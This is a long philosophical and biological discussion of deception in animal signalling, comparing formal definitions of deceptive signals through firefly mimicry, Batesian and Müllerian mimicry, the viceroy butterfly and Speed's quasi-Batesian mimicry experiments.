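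In *Propositional content in signalling systems* (2014), Birch showed that no signal can be false under this rule. A signal is false only if someone sends it in a state it excludes, but it excludes a state only if senders never send it in that state.

Birch rejects repairs that treat a state as excluded once its probability is low enough, partly because of the philosopher Fred Dretske's argument that if one signal means A and another means B, the two together should mean A and B. Suppose the limit is 0.2. The *Photuris*, at 0.17, is excluded, and the flash means "a *Photinus* female is here". If a male sees replies from two patches, each reply means that its patch holds a mate. But the probability that both do is only 0.83 × 0.83, or 0.69, so the chance that at least one holds a predator is 0.31, which is over the limit. The two replies together would therefore not mean that both patches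 hold mates.

Skyrms had considered it an advantage of his definition of deception that it doesn't require false content, but he later came to think that false content mattered. In *Propositional content in signals*, Skyrms and Barrett (2019) point out that if we treated human conversation the same way, it would contain no falsehoods either. A street vendor who says "This is a genuine Rolex" would mean only that the watch is a Rolex or that he is trying to sell a fake.

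Theories of signal content avoid this result by taking the flash's meaning from a reference situation in which only mates send it, then applying that meaning to the flashes that predators send. Each theory needs a reason for choosing that situation other than that it gives the right answer for fireflies.

### If hunters could not afford to flash

Birch's reference situation is a separating equilibrium, in which each state has its own signal. A signal's content is the information it would carry at the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's actual behaviour. If the game has several such equilibria, the nearest is roughly the one that requires the smallest change in behaviour. If it has none, Birch looks for the smallest change in costs or payoffs that would create one.

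His worked example is the Philip Sidney game, in which a potential donor has a relative who may be needy or healthy and who can signal for help. Let b be the value of help to a healthy relative, c the relative's loss from signalling, d the donor's loss from helping and r the degree of relatedness. A healthy relative gains by signalling if b is greater than c + rd. With b = 0.5, c = 0.1, d = 0.4 and r = 0.5, the threshold is 0.3 and some healthy relatives will signal. If c rises to 0.3, the threshold reaches 0.5 and only the needy have a reason to signal. At that equilibrium the signal means "I am needy", so a healthy relative who sends it in the original game, where c = 0.1, signals something false.

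The same steps work for the firefly. Suppose either kind of female gains 10 from an approaching male. If a *Photuris* lost more than 10 by answering *Photinus* males, she would stay silent, and only *Photinus* females would reply. A flash would then raise the probability that a mate is present to 1. Its content is therefore "a *Photinus* female is here", which is false when a *Photuris* sends it in the actual population. The account requires only that we can describe the conditions under which *Photinus* would live without mimics, not that it ever did.

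The difficulty is that the flash's content depends on how one divides the world into states. At the imagined equilibrium, there is silence both when the patch is empty and when a *Photuris* keeps quiet, so the signals match the states one to one only if these count as a single state, "no mate". One could equally well divide the world into "a firefly that answers" and "nobody". Flash and silence already separate those two states, so the nearest separating equilibrium is the actual one and the content is "mate or predator" again. Birch calls this the partition problem and doesn't solve it, though he suggests that one might merge states only if they always have the same payoffs.

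That suggestion rules out "a firefly that answers" as the flash's meaning, because a mate is worth 10 to the male and a predator −40. But it also requires the signals to distinguish the predator from an empty patch, which is worth 0. Two signals cannot separate three states, so either *Photuris* or the *Photinus* females would need a new one. The old flash would mean a mate if *Photuris* adopted the new signal, but a predator if the *Photinus* females did. In that second case, every honest female's current flash would be false. Birch raises a larger version of this problem, with 100 states and 99 signals, and concedes that no equilibrium is clearly the nearest.

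One could break the tie by choosing the option that requires the fewest fireflies to change their signal. The rarer sender would then change, and that is usually the predator. But if males escape nine times in ten, so that meeting a *Photuris* means an average loss of 4, approaching still benefits them on average when two replies in three come from predators (10/3 − 8/3 = 0.67). The count would then assign the flash to the predators. It seems wrong for the meaning of a mating signal to depend on which sender is more common.

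Skyrms and Barrett describe another case in which Birch's rule gives an odd result. Sender and receiver have the same interests, and there are three equally likely states. The sender uses signal 1 in states 1 and 2, and in state 3 it usually sends signal 3 but occasionally signal 2. The nearest separating equilibrium assigns signal 2 to state 2, so Birch's rule would give signal 2 the meaning "state 2". Since the sender uses signal 2 only in state 3, every use of it would be false, even though sender and receiver have no reason to deceive each other.

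### Where both parties gain

Skyrms and Barrett take the flash's meaning from encounters in which sender and receiver share an interest. Their firefly game has four states: a *Photinus* female ready to mate, a *Photinus* female not interested, a *Photuris* ready to eat, and a *Photuris* not interested. Females flash in the first and third states, and males approach a flash. Male and female *Photinus* share an interest in finding each other, but a *Photuris* and her prey do not. Without the *Photuris* encounters, females flash only when ready to mate, and males come only when a female flashes. The flash therefore means "I am a sexually receptive *Photinus*, ready to mate", and it keeps this meaning when a *Photuris* sends it.

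The rule applies to more than fireflies. Under it, a bird's alarm call means "predator" even if the bird sometimes uses it to steal food, and "Louis Vuitton" keeps its usual meaning even if most of the handbags sold under that name are fakes. The paper suggests that people who write dictionaries tacitly follow the same rule. Since the proportion of fakes doesn't matter, the meaning of a firefly's flash doesn't depend on how many of the fireflies producing it are mimics.

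A sceptic could object that the rule assumes the answer. Skyrms and Barrett separate the context of an encounter from the state that the sender observes, and for the firefly the relevant context is the sender's species, which is what the male needs to know. If the theorist excludes every encounter with a *Photuris*, the flash cannot mean that a *Photuris* is present. One can reply that the payoffs determine which encounters to exclude. Both parties gain when a male meets a *Photinus* female, but only one gains when he meets a *Photuris*, and these payoffs don't depend on anyone's view of deception. This reply seems good enough for fireflies. But when sender and receiver never share an interest, the signal has no meaning on their account, as Skyrms and Barrett admit.

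Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, also look for shared gains but don't divide the game into contexts. They ask which states help to keep both parties using the signal as they do. Each party's baseline is its average payoff if the receiver ignored all signals and always chose the single act that was best for the receiver overall. Shea et al. then compare each party's payoff with its baseline in each state where senders send the signal. If both payoffs are higher, the state's score is the smaller gain multiplied by the probability of that state after the signal. Otherwise the state scores zero. They divide each score by the total and call the resulting list, which sums to 1, the signal's functional content.

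In the *Photinus* example, a male that ignored replies would do slightly better by flying to every patch than by flying to none. He would average 0.2, and senders would average 1.2 (0.12 × 10).

| State | Male's gain over baseline | Sender's gain over baseline | Score | Functional content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Photinus* female | 9.8 | 8.8 | 0.83 × 8.8 = 7.3 | 1 |
| *Photuris* female | −40.2 | 8.8 | 0 | 0 |
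| Neither | no reply | no reply | 0 | 0 |

The flash's content is "a *Photinus* female is here". Skyrms and Barrett did the same calculation for their four-state game, assuming that a male who saw no flash would stay where he was, and got the same answer.

The answer depends on whether we require both sender and receiver to gain. If only the sender's gain counted, the flash's content would again be "mate or predator", because *Photuris* females keep replying for the meals. Shea and colleagues accept that one could reasonably list the sender's and receiver's contents separately. But a reason to require both to gain is that the signalling persists because of the mates and despite the predators. *Photinus* males and females would carry on as before if all the *Photuris* disappeared, but if only *Photuris* females replied, males would lose by approaching and selection would favour those that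 stayed away. Davis, in *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!*, found that the probabilities do not capture this asymmetry.

The formula works less well elsewhere. One of Shea and colleagues' own games has three equally likely states but only two signals, and the sender and receiver have identical payoffs. They do best to use one signal for the first two states, and the receiver's response earns 7 in the first and 4 in the second. Ignoring signals would also earn them 4 on average, so the second state scores zero and the signal means "the first state", although the sender uses it just as often in the second. Half of its uses are therefore false, even though both players are doing as well as two signals allow. Shea and colleagues present a later game, in which low-quality males imitate high-quality ones, as their first with false content, but by their own figures this earlier game already has it.

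They do not call such a signal deceptive, because their definition also requires the receiver to act in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. When a false signal could cause this but doesn't, they call it attempted deception. Most of the exchanges in the Mexican forest would count as attempts, because few ended in a capture.

### Whether the flash had to be honest first

Birch, Skyrms and Barrett, and Shea and colleagues all define the flash's meaning without appealing to a time before the mimicry. Skyrms and Barrett's computer simulation of capuchin monkeys, which give false alarm calls to steal food, does begin with a period of honest signalling. A sender and a receiver first learn, by simple reinforcement, to use one call for "predator" and another for "no predator". The sender can then give the predator call on occasions when no predator is near and lying would benefit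 it. These occasions made up a quarter of all rounds. The sender learned to lie on about 90% of them, and the calls usually kept their meanings. When the occasions were much more frequent, the lies eventually destroyed the meanings. Although honest use came first in the simulation, Skyrms and Barrett's theory bases a signal's content on the encounters that are honest now.

A theory of this kind has trouble if the honest senders disappear, and biologists have found mimicry that persists in some places where the model species is absent. This can't happen for long with the firefly's flash, because without *Photinus* females, the *Photinus* males would die out within a generation.

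The equilibrium requirement causes more trouble. Shea and colleagues allow functional content only in a system that selection is holding at equilibrium. When *Photuris* first copied the flash and the males had not yet adapted, the system was presumably not at equilibrium, so on a strict reading the flash had no functional content and could not have been false. Fallis and Lewis (2019) thought the opposite, that the flash was deceptive only at the beginning. Both results are hard to accept, because the *Photuris* does the same thing to the male before and after the males adapt. The problem also arises in present-day systems. *Problems for Predictive Information* (2020) points to deceptive signals in natural systems that are not evolutionarily stable.

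### False representations in the receiver

Artiga and Paternotte look for the falsehood in the receiver instead of in the signal. In their earlier paper, *Deception*, they proposed that something is deceptive if and only if it has the function of causing a misinformative state. They added that causing a failure to acquire information might also count. Birch, and later Fallis and Lewis, asked what "misinformative" meant. If a misinformative state is a false belief, the definition excludes the deception of animals that have no beliefs, perhaps including all insects. If it is any state that raises the probability of something false, the definition includes far too much. Even the honest *Photinus* reply would count, because it raises the probability that the sender is a predator.

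In reply, *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte 2023) defines deception as a kind of mimicry. A trait is deceptive if and only if its function is to cause, by being a partial copy of some other thing, the same representational state in the receiver as that thing's trait would cause, but with false content. Artiga and Paternotte no longer count causing a failure to acquire information as deception, because they think that hiding the truth is not deceptive.

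A *Photinus* female's reply puts the male into an internal state that represents a mate and makes him approach. A *Photuris* female partly copies the reply and puts him into the same state. Selection maintains her copy because it has this effect, so producing the state is the copy's function. Under the definition, the state is false because no mate is there, regardless of what proportion of the senders are predators or how well calibrated the male is.

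The definition's verdict depends on copying. If a *Photuris* female caught unchoosy *Photinus* males with the reply she gives to males of her own species, they would make the same fatal mistake, but the definition would probably not count her reply as deceptive, because she would not be copying anything. This doubt does not arise for *Photuris versicolor*, which changes its reply to suit the male.

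The harder question is why the male's state represents a mate and not "a mate or a *Photuris*". Artiga and Paternotte require that the correct theory of content not make such states true by adding an "or", and they suggest several theories that might meet this requirement, including those of Birch, Skyrms and Barrett, and Shea and colleagues. Their definition therefore depends on another theory to solve the problem of the always-true message.

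One candidate is a teleological theory, on which a state represents whatever the mechanism that produces it has the function of detecting. Males that flew towards replies left offspring because some of the replies came from *Photinus* females, never because a *Photuris* had answered. Selection therefore favoured the mechanism because it found mates, and would have done so even if some of the senders had always been predators. This argument doesn't require anyone to reconstruct how the mimicry began. Nelson (2014) notes that the precise origin of deceptive signals is often difficult to determine, and argues for considering them in terms of their function.

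The same history is also consistent with the male's state representing only the delayed light. A male *Photinus ignitus* approaches a flash that comes 5.5 seconds after his own, and each of his ancestors that found a mate this way also found a light with that delay. If his state represents only that light, it is true even when a *Photuris* produces the flash. Birch mentions this difficulty, known as functional indeterminacy, as a standard problem for theories that derive content from functions. One response is that the state represents whatever must be present for the receiver's action to benefit him. A delayed light without a female of his species does not benefit a male, so on this view his state represents the female. The verdict that the flash is deceptive therefore depends on a further choice among theories of content.

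### Whether a male firefly represents anything

Theories of signal content don't have to settle whether the receiver has representational states, because a receiver in a signalling game needs only payoffs and a way of responding to signals. Birch hopes that philosophers may eventually explain mental representation itself as a form of internal signalling. Artiga and Paternotte's definition does require the receiver to have a representational state, though they would be happy to call it something else. The state must be about some aspect of the world and have conditions under which it is accurate, but it need not involve beliefs or concepts.

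By that standard, a male *Photinus* probably qualifies. He responds to some delays and not others, and a reply affects where he flies next. But the standard is so low that it's unclear which organisms it excludes. Bacteria communicate, and if they represent nothing, they cannot deceive on this definition. Artiga and Paternotte answer that bacteria may have a minimal form of cognition. If they don't, Artiga and Paternotte say, bacterial "deception" only looks like deception because it shares some typical features, such as benefiting the sender and harming the receiver. The second answer is weak because anyone whose definition leaves out an awkward case could give it.

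Some researchers are also sceptical about the content of the signals themselves. According to *The Content of Animal Signals* (Stegmann 2018), most researchers who study animal communication turn to quantitative concepts of information when pressed, and some would rather do without information altogether. Neither group has an obvious need to call the flash false, because the first can measure how it changes the probabilities and the second can describe what it makes the male do.

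### Krstić's case against starting from signals

Krstić (2023), in *We Should Move on from Signalling-Based Analyses of Biological Deception*, argues that analyses based on signals cannot explain a range of cases, including those in which the deceiver sends no signal. He thinks two other kinds of analysis can. One treats deception as manipulation, but manipulation still has no satisfactory definition, so he considers the other, the functional analysis, the best current theory. On this analysis, something is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead and it does mislead. *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* applies a single functional view to animals, people who deceive others and people who deceive themselves. Krstić objects to signalling games only as the basis for a general theory of biological deception.

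According to Artiga and Paternotte, Fallis and Lewis had already suggested a way to bring such cases into signalling games by treating a twig as a "degenerate" sender whose interests never vary. An insect that resembles a twig can then count as imitating a signal. This keeps the mathematics of signalling games usable, but it stretches the idea of a sender a long way. Artiga and Paternotte also consider a more modest reply, which is to treat signals as the central cases of deception and extend the theory to the others later. They call this viable, but they see no reason why a stick insect should be a less typical deceiver than a firefly.

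They also raise an objection that applies to signals. If you distrust me, I may truthfully tell you that a road is dangerous so that you will believe it is safe. I have then deceived you with a true statement, so deception doesn't require false signal content, even where there is a signal. The example does need a receiver who doubts the sender and a sender who knows it, and nobody has shown that fireflies do anything of the kind.

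The flash of a *Photuris* is a signal on every account, so Krstić's objection doesn't change the verdict on it. His own formula requires the flash to mislead, which raises the earlier question again. If misleading means making the male's probabilities less accurate overall, a *Photuris* does not mislead a calibrated male, at least by the logarithmic rule. Her flash is then not deceptive, even though it has the function of luring him. If misleading means causing a false representation, she deceives him. Krstić's formula also requires success, whereas Artiga and Paternotte's definition requires only the function. When a male ignores her reply, it is still deceptive on their definition but not on Krstić's.

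## Batesian mimicry: harmless species with borrowed warning colours

A *Photuris* female uses a copied signal to lure male fireflies, but many harmless animals use one to keep predators away. Hoverflies have the yellow and black stripes of wasps, and several harmless snakes have the coloured rings of venomous coral snakes. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry when the mimic is edible and the model species is not. A predator that avoids the model species also avoids the mimic and misses a meal, but unlike the male firefly, it doesn't risk its life by responding to the signal. The predator may even be right that the animal it sees probably belongs to the model species, which makes it harder to say that the mimic has deceived it.

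### Bates's idea and the experiments

In 1862, the English entomologist Henry Walter Bates suggested that an edible species could gain protection by resembling a distasteful one. He had seen butterflies of different species in the Amazon with very similar wing markings. Resemblance alone doesn't prove his explanation. Researchers also need to show that predators spare the mimic, and that they do so because of the distasteful species, known as the model. Kikuchi and Pfennig (2013), in *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection*, warn that researchers have not directly tested this benefit in many supposed cases of mimicry.

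Mostler tested Batesian mimicry in 1935 with laboratory-reared birds of several species. The birds had no experience of stinging insects and eagerly attacked bumblebees, honeybees, wasps and the harmless insects that resemble them. They learned to reject the stinging insects, and after an encounter with a wasp they also avoided its mimics, even rather crude ones. Since the birds had attacked all these insects at first, their later caution must have come mostly from experience rather than an inborn fear of stripes.

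In the early 1960s, Jane and Lincoln Brower tested toads with honeybees and droneflies, harmless flies that look like honeybees. Toads that had been stung by the bees later refused many of the droneflies, while toads without that experience readily ate them.

Pfennig and colleagues tested coral snake mimicry in the field in 2001 with plasticine snakes. Some replicas had rings in the colours of a coral snake, some had the same colours in lengthwise stripes, and some were plain brown. The researchers set them out in the Carolinas and Arizona, both where coral snakes live and where they don't, and checked them for marks left by wild carnivores. Predators avoided the ringed replicas only where coral snakes lived. Comparison with the striped replicas helped to show that the rings mattered and not just the bright colours.

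Protection also depends on how common the model species is. Mostler's work suggested that birds are more likely to attack stinging insects after they have met edible look-alikes, so mimics weaken the warning that protects them. Each mimic therefore gains less from the pattern as mimics become more common, which biologists call negative frequency dependence. Harper and Pfennig reported in 2007 that, as a consequence, harmless scarlet kingsnakes resemble coral snakes most closely at the edge of the coral snake's range, where coral snakes are rare and predators have less reason to avoid a doubtful copy. Deeper inside the range, a poorer resemblance still gives kingsnakes enough protection.

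### A predator that is probably right

In an invented example, 5% of the prey in a wood belong to a defended species with a bright pattern, 15% are harmless mimics with the same pattern, and 80% are harmless and plain. A predator gains 1 by eating harmless prey, loses 5 by attacking defended prey, and gets nothing by leaving prey alone.

| Prey | Share of all prey | Share of prey with the pattern | Payoff to the predator if it attacks |
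|---|---|---|---|
| Defended species | 0.05 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Mimic | 0.15 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Plain prey | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |

A calibrated predator that sees the pattern should therefore assign a 75% probability to the prey being harmless. If it attacks, its expected payoff is (0.75 × 1) − (0.25 × 5), or −0.5, so it should leave the prey alone. When the prey is a mimic, the predator misses a meal even though it correctly judged the prey to be probably harmless and made the best choice available.

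On the traditional definition, this cannot be deception even if the mimic had intentions, because the predator doesn't believe anything false. But a poker player who folds to a large bet may also think that his opponent is probably bluffing. If such a bluff deceives him, then a mimic can still deceive a predator that judges the odds correctly.

A mimic's display meets all of Skyrms's conditions for deception. It raises the probability that the prey is defended, which is false, from 0.05 to 0.25. A fully informed predator would eat the mimic, so the mimic gains from the predator's uncertainty and the predator loses. A defended animal's display also counts as misinformation, because it raises the probability that the animal is a mimic from 0.15 to 0.75. But a fully informed predator would still leave the defended animal alone, so neither party gains or loses and the payoff conditions fail.

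The accuracy-based definition gives different answers depending on how one divides the prey into states. With the three states in the table, a mimic's pattern makes the predator far more accurate. The predator's probability for the true state rises from 0.15 to 0.75, and its inaccuracy falls from 2.74 bits to 0.42 by the logarithmic rule and from 1.37 to 0.13 by the Brier rule. With only two states, "harmless" and "defended", the probability for the true state falls from 0.95 to 0.75, and inaccuracy rises from 0.07 bits to 0.42 by the logarithmic rule and from 0.005 to 0.125 by the Brier rule.

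The three-state answer would be awkward for Fallis and Lewis, who begin their paper with butterflies and fireflies as animals that have evolved to mislead. They don't work through the butterflies, but for the fireflies they rely on the argument that ruling out a false state misleads nobody, and a mimic's pattern does rule out a false state, plain prey. The case for merging states is better here than it was with the fireflies, because a mimic and a plain insect are worth exactly the same to the predator, whereas the *Photinus* male's payoff from approaching differed in all three states. Birch suggests that one may merge states only if they always have the same payoffs, which would allow "mimic" and "plain" to become "harmless". The accuracy-based definition then counts the mimic as deceptive, even though the predator is perfectly calibrated.

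The two-state description also explains how the mimic benefits. With these payoffs, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance that the prey is defended is below one in six. Before the predator sees the pattern, that chance is one in twenty, so it would attack. To deter a calibrated predator that would otherwise attack, a harmless mimic must raise the predator's estimate of that chance above one in six, which makes the predator less accurate about whether the prey is harmless. The three-state firefly example had no such link between the sender's benefit and the receiver's inaccuracy.

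However, this verdict depends on the payoffs being exactly equal. If mimics were slightly less nutritious than plain prey, worth 0.99 instead of 1, they would form a separate state and their pattern would no longer mislead anyone. A better rule might merge all the states in which the same act is best for the receiver. A predator should eat both mimics and plain prey, so the mimic would still be deceptive. A male firefly can do no better than stay away, whether a patch is empty or holds a *Photuris* female, so those states would also merge and her reply would mislead him. The three cups would remain separate because each requires a different choice, so seeing an empty cup would still mislead nobody.

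This rule matches common judgement in all three cases, but under it, whether a signal misleads a receiver depends on what the receiver can do about it. The rule also doesn't help with the hostile witness who sends a searcher the wrong way, because the four directions require four different acts and so stay separate.

### How many mimics a warning can support

Under Godfrey-Smith's test, the mimic is deceptive if predators would stop avoiding the pattern once mimics became more common. In the wood, predators do better to avoid the pattern as long as there are fewer than five mimics for each defended animal. At five to one, the expected gain from the mimics equals the expected loss from the defended species, and above that ratio predators do better to attack everything with the pattern. The mimic's use of the pattern is therefore non-maintaining, and so deceptive. More defended animals, by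 contrast, would give predators more reason to stay away.

The limit comes from the payoffs. If a mistake costs c and a harmless meal is worth b, avoidance pays as long as

mimics / defended animals < c / b

A species with a painful sting can therefore protect many more mimics than one with a mildly unpleasant taste.

The mimics need not stay at 15% of the prey. While predators avoid the pattern, mimics survive better than plain prey, so their share should grow until something else limits it or the ratio reaches five to one. Suppose mimics increase to 25% and plain prey shrink to 70%. A calibrated predator that sees the pattern then gives "harmless" a probability of 0.83, compared with 0.95 before it looked. By the two-state version of the accuracy-based definition, the pattern still misleads the predator, and it will do so however many mimics there are, as long as the defended species has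 the pattern and some harmless prey do not. The pattern misleads less as mimics become more common, but adaptation by the predators never reduces the effect to zero.

Fallis and Lewis's formula for Godfrey-Smith's test uses how often senders in a given state send the signal, so applying it again requires choosing the states. If "mimic" is a separate state, every animal in it already has the pattern, so the signal's frequency can't increase and the use isn't non-maintaining. If the state is "harmless", about 16% of the animals in it have the pattern, and predators change their response once more than 26% do. The use is then non-maintaining, as Godfrey-Smith's own words would suggest.

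The formula has an odd consequence when the model species is very dangerous. Suppose that a predator loses more than 19 by attacking a defended animal. Even if every harmless animal in the wood had the pattern, the predator's expected payoff from an attack would be less than (0.95 × 1) − (0.05 × 19) = 0, so it would keep avoiding the pattern. The use would then count as maintaining, and a harmless snake that resembled a deadly one would not be deceptive, precisely because the deadly one was so dangerous. One can reply that a predator surrounded by prey it dares not eat would soon be hungry enough to value a meal much more highly, which would lower the ratio c/b. This reply is reasonable, but it means that the payoffs change with the number of mimics, and the formula treats them as fixed.

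Kikuchi and Pfennig use similar reasoning to explain why many mimics are such poor copies. Most of the harmless snakes that mimic coral snakes in Central and South America resemble them only roughly. A predator can never perfectly distinguish mimics from the model species, so it has to decide how different from the model an animal must look before it is worth attacking. Where it should draw the line depends on how serious a mistake would be, how valuable the meal is, the relative numbers of the two species and what other food is available.

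Suppose that 60% of the mimics in the wood have a visible flaw that only 15% of defended animals share. There are then twelve flawed mimics for each flawed defended animal (0.09 to 0.0075). A predator should attack flawed animals if the harm from a mistake is 5, but avoid them if it is 15. In the second case, the mimic survives even though the predator is about 92% sure that the animal is harmless, only slightly less sure than before it looked. Kikuchi and Pfennig compare eleven explanations for imperfect mimicry and find the most support for this one, that selection for a closer resemblance weakens once a mimic is good enough. They add that biologists have studied only a few groups of species thoroughly.

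A bird with enough time might see that a hoverfly isn't a wasp, but the hoverfly may escape while the bird looks, and a hurried bird may do better to avoid anything with stripes. The signalling game leaves out this time pressure because it gives the receiver all the information in a signal at once.

Mimics also harm the defended species, because predators that have eaten mimics are more likely to attack it. Many theoretical models predict that the defended species will evolve a different pattern in response, but Kikuchi and Pfennig think the mimics will usually evolve to match it. A mimic that resembles the defended species slightly more closely gains protection, whereas a defended animal with an unusual pattern meets predators that have not learned to avoid it.

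### Which species make up the population

The result of McWhirter's misuse test depends on which senders count as the population. If the population is every animal in the wood with the pattern, learning that the sender is a mimic would raise the probability of "harmless" from 0.75 to 1 and lower the probability of "defended" from 0.25 to 0. Both of McWhirter's inequalities and the payoff conditions then hold, so the mimic's pattern is deceptive.

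Both inequalities also hold for the defended species. If the sender is known to belong to it, the probability of "defended" is 1, compared with 0.25 for the population, and the probability of "harmless" is 0, compared with 0.75. The defended species therefore counts as misusing its own warning, even though it had the pattern first and the pattern works because the species tastes bad. "Misuse" is a poor name for this condition, since an honest sender meets it whenever mimics are present. Only the payoff conditions keep the defended species from counting as deceptive, because a fully informed predator would avoid it anyway.

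If the population consists only of mimics, however, there is no deception under McWhirter's definition. Every mimic has the pattern and is harmless, so no individual departs from the general practice and there is no misuse. Artiga and Paternotte notice that mimicry between species seems to provide counterexamples to the definition for this reason. They excuse McWhirter because he considers only populations whose members signal to one another, in which any individual may be sender or receiver. In *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, McWhirter applies the definition to begging chicks and bluffing mantis shrimps, and in both cases the sender and receiver belong to the same species. Applying the definition to Batesian mimicry extends its scope, because the mimicry involves at least three species.

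The most natural way to extend the population is to include every sender whose signal the receiver cannot tell apart from the others. This fits McWhirter's appeal to what receivers have learned. A bird learns about a pattern from every animal that has it, regardless of species, so the mimic and its model both belong in the population. This makes the mimic deceptive, which is the right result, but the population then depends on the predator's experience rather than on which animals interbreed.

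The relevant population of senders may not be local. Kikuchi and Pfennig point out that some mimics live where the model species is absent, and that predators migrating from elsewhere may still protect them. A bird that learned about coral snakes in one region and meets a harmless mimic in another has been dealing with a population of senders that spans both. For a bird that has always lived among only the mimics, the calibrated response is to eat them. The same snake can then be deceptive towards the first bird and not the second, on Skyrms's definition as well as McWhirter's. That seems acceptable, since the second bird isn't fooled, and Pfennig's plasticine snakes suggest that real predators differ in this way between regions.

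### Two species that both taste bad

In the late 1870s, the biologist Fritz Müller explained why two distasteful species might also come to look alike. Each young predator has to attack a few distasteful animals before it learns to avoid them. If two species share a pattern, a predator that learns to avoid one also avoids the other, so each species loses fewer members. This is Müllerian mimicry, and it often involves more than two species.

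Müllerian mimicry is a good test of a definition of deception because the pattern correctly indicates that the prey is distasteful. The predator cannot tell which species it has found, but it would avoid both. Not everyone agrees that such mimicry can be free of deception. Artiga and Paternotte report that one biologist, Font, regards deception as a hallmark of mimicry, while another, Jamie, recognises mimicry that deceives nobody and includes some Müllerian cases in it. They side with Jamie, though earlier in the same paper they list Müllerian mimicry among the central cases of deception. That is presumably a slip, since the rest of their argument depends on separating Müllerian mimicry from deception.

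Suppose that two defended species with the same pattern each make up 5% of the prey and the remaining 90% are plain and harmless. When an animal of one species displays the pattern, the probability of each defended species rises tenfold to 0.5, including that of the absent one. This is misinformation by Skyrms's condition, but his payoff conditions exclude it from deception because a fully informed predator would have behaved the same way. McWhirter's two inequalities also hold if each species is a separate state, so his definition also needs the payoff conditions to exclude the case.

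The accuracy-based definition cannot use a benefit condition for this purpose, because both species benefit from the pattern and neither has it by accident. The exclusion has to come from the requirement that the signal mislead. The signal does not mislead here, because it reduces inaccuracy about which species is present from 4.32 bits to 1 by the logarithmic rule and from about 1.7 to 0.5 by the Brier rule.

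The Brier rule causes a problem again when one defended species is much rarer than the other. If one makes up 2% of the prey and the other 50%, the probabilities are the same as in the firefly example with plentiful mates. When a predator sees a member of the rarer species, its Brier score rises from 1.44 to 1.85, which means its beliefs become less accurate. The rarer species would then count as deceptive, although it tastes as bad as its pattern suggests. Treating the two species as one state, "defended", removes the problem, because the probability of the true state then rises from 0.52 to 1. This gives anyone who combines the accuracy-based definition with the Brier rule a reason to merge states that doesn't depend on the argument about Batesian mimics.

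Godfrey-Smith's test excludes Müllerian mimicry without comparing payoffs with those under full information. As either defended species becomes more common, predators have more reason to avoid the pattern the two species share. This positive frequency dependence is the clearest difference between Müllerian and Batesian mimicry.

Artiga and Paternotte reject conditions about benefit and harm, so they cannot use them to exclude Müllerian mimicry. If they also accepted Skyrms's account of misinformation, a distasteful monarch butterfly might count as deceptive, because its pattern makes it more probable that a similar distasteful butterfly is present. This is one reason they require a false representation in the receiver. They hold that Müllerian mimics merely hide which species is present.

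Their answer depends on what the predator's state represents. By their definition of mimicry, a distasteful butterfly that mimics the monarch has the function of causing the same state in a predator as the monarch does. If that state represents a monarch, it is false when the mimic causes it, and Müllerian mimicry is deceptive after all. If it represents distasteful prey, it is true whichever butterfly causes it. The second reading better fits the view that a state represents whatever must be present for the receiver's action to benefit the receiver, because avoiding the prey benefits the predator whenever the prey is distasteful. That reading also correctly implies that a Batesian mimic causes a false state, because the mimic is palatable.

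| Definition | Is the harmless mimic deceptive? | What excludes the Müllerian mimic |
|---|---|---|
| Skyrms's definition | Yes | Payoff conditions: an informed predator would avoid it too |
| Accuracy-based definition | Yes, if "mimic" and "plain prey" form one state | The pattern makes the predator more accurate |
| Non-maintaining use | Yes, if more mimics would end the avoidance | More defended animals strengthen the avoidance |
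| Misuse | Yes, if both species belong to the population | Payoff conditions |
| False-content definition | Yes, if the predator's state represents defended prey | The predator's state is true |

### The viceroy

Biologists have treated the viceroy butterfly of North America as a Müllerian mimic since Ritland and Brower published a test of its palatability in 1991. For most of the twentieth century, textbooks had used it as their standard example of Batesian mimicry, because it is orange and black like the monarch and biologists thought it was edible. Ritland and Brower removed the wings of butterflies from several species and offered the abdomens to red-winged blackbirds, so that the birds had to judge by taste alone. The birds found viceroys as unpalatable as monarchs, and more unpalatable than Florida queens, which viceroys also resemble. Artiga and Paternotte use the viceroy and the monarch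 as their example of Müllerian mimicry.

The reclassification changed the verdict on the viceroy under every definition in the table, although nobody had learned anything new about its wings or how birds respond to them. Biologists had been wrong about the payoff from eating it. A bird that refuses a viceroy after tasting a monarch behaves the same way whether or not the viceroy is edible, and a bird that always avoids the pattern never learns which is true. Observers cannot tell whether a signal is deceptive from the signal and the response alone. They also need to know what would have happened if the receiver had acted differently.

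Even the new label may be too simple. Prudic and colleagues reported in 2019 that viceroys have stronger chemical defences, and taste worse to predators, where queens are less common. Where queens are plentiful, viceroys are less well defended and depend more on the resemblance. The viceroy's warning colours may therefore be close to honest in some places and more deceptive in others.

### When one species tastes worse than the other

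Two distasteful species are unlikely to be equally distasteful, and biologists have argued since the 1990s about how this affects mimicry between them. Milius, in *Rethinking Bad Taste*, traces the dispute to a mathematical model by Mike Speed of the University of Liverpool. In Speed's model, a predator learns to avoid very nasty prey after a single encounter but goes on eating mildly nasty prey in small amounts. Two equally nasty species that look alike protect each other, as Müller thought. But as one of them becomes milder, the protection weakens, and predators begin to attack the nastier species more than they would if it had no look-alike. In 1993 Speed proposed the name quasi-Batesian mimicry for this relationship, in which the milder species, though distasteful, harms its partner as a Batesian mimic would.

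Critics doubted that it happens in nature. James Mallet and Mathieu Joron argued that the model mishandled how changes in the number of prey affect their chances of survival. Angus MacDougall and Marian Stamp Dawkins proposed that mimicry also has an advantage. Animals tend to make fewer mistakes when they have fewer kinds of things to tell apart, so a predator that meets fewer distinct patterns should attack distasteful prey by mistake less often. In their computer model, this could offset the harm that a cheating species does.

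To test the idea, Speed's group needed prey that no bird had met before, so they made some from pastry dough, dyed it various colours and placed it on cards of contrasting colours. They used mustard and quinine to make some of it very nasty and smaller doses to make some half-nasty, and left the rest good to eat. In the spring of 1995, they put out 85 of these prey on each of two Liverpool lawns every day for 40 days, and they repeated the experiment the next spring. Blackbirds, sparrows, robins and starlings came to feed. During one period, when a very nasty prey and its half-nasty mimic were present in equal numbers, birds attacked the very nasty prey more often than another that was just as nasty but had no mimic, as Speed's model predicted.

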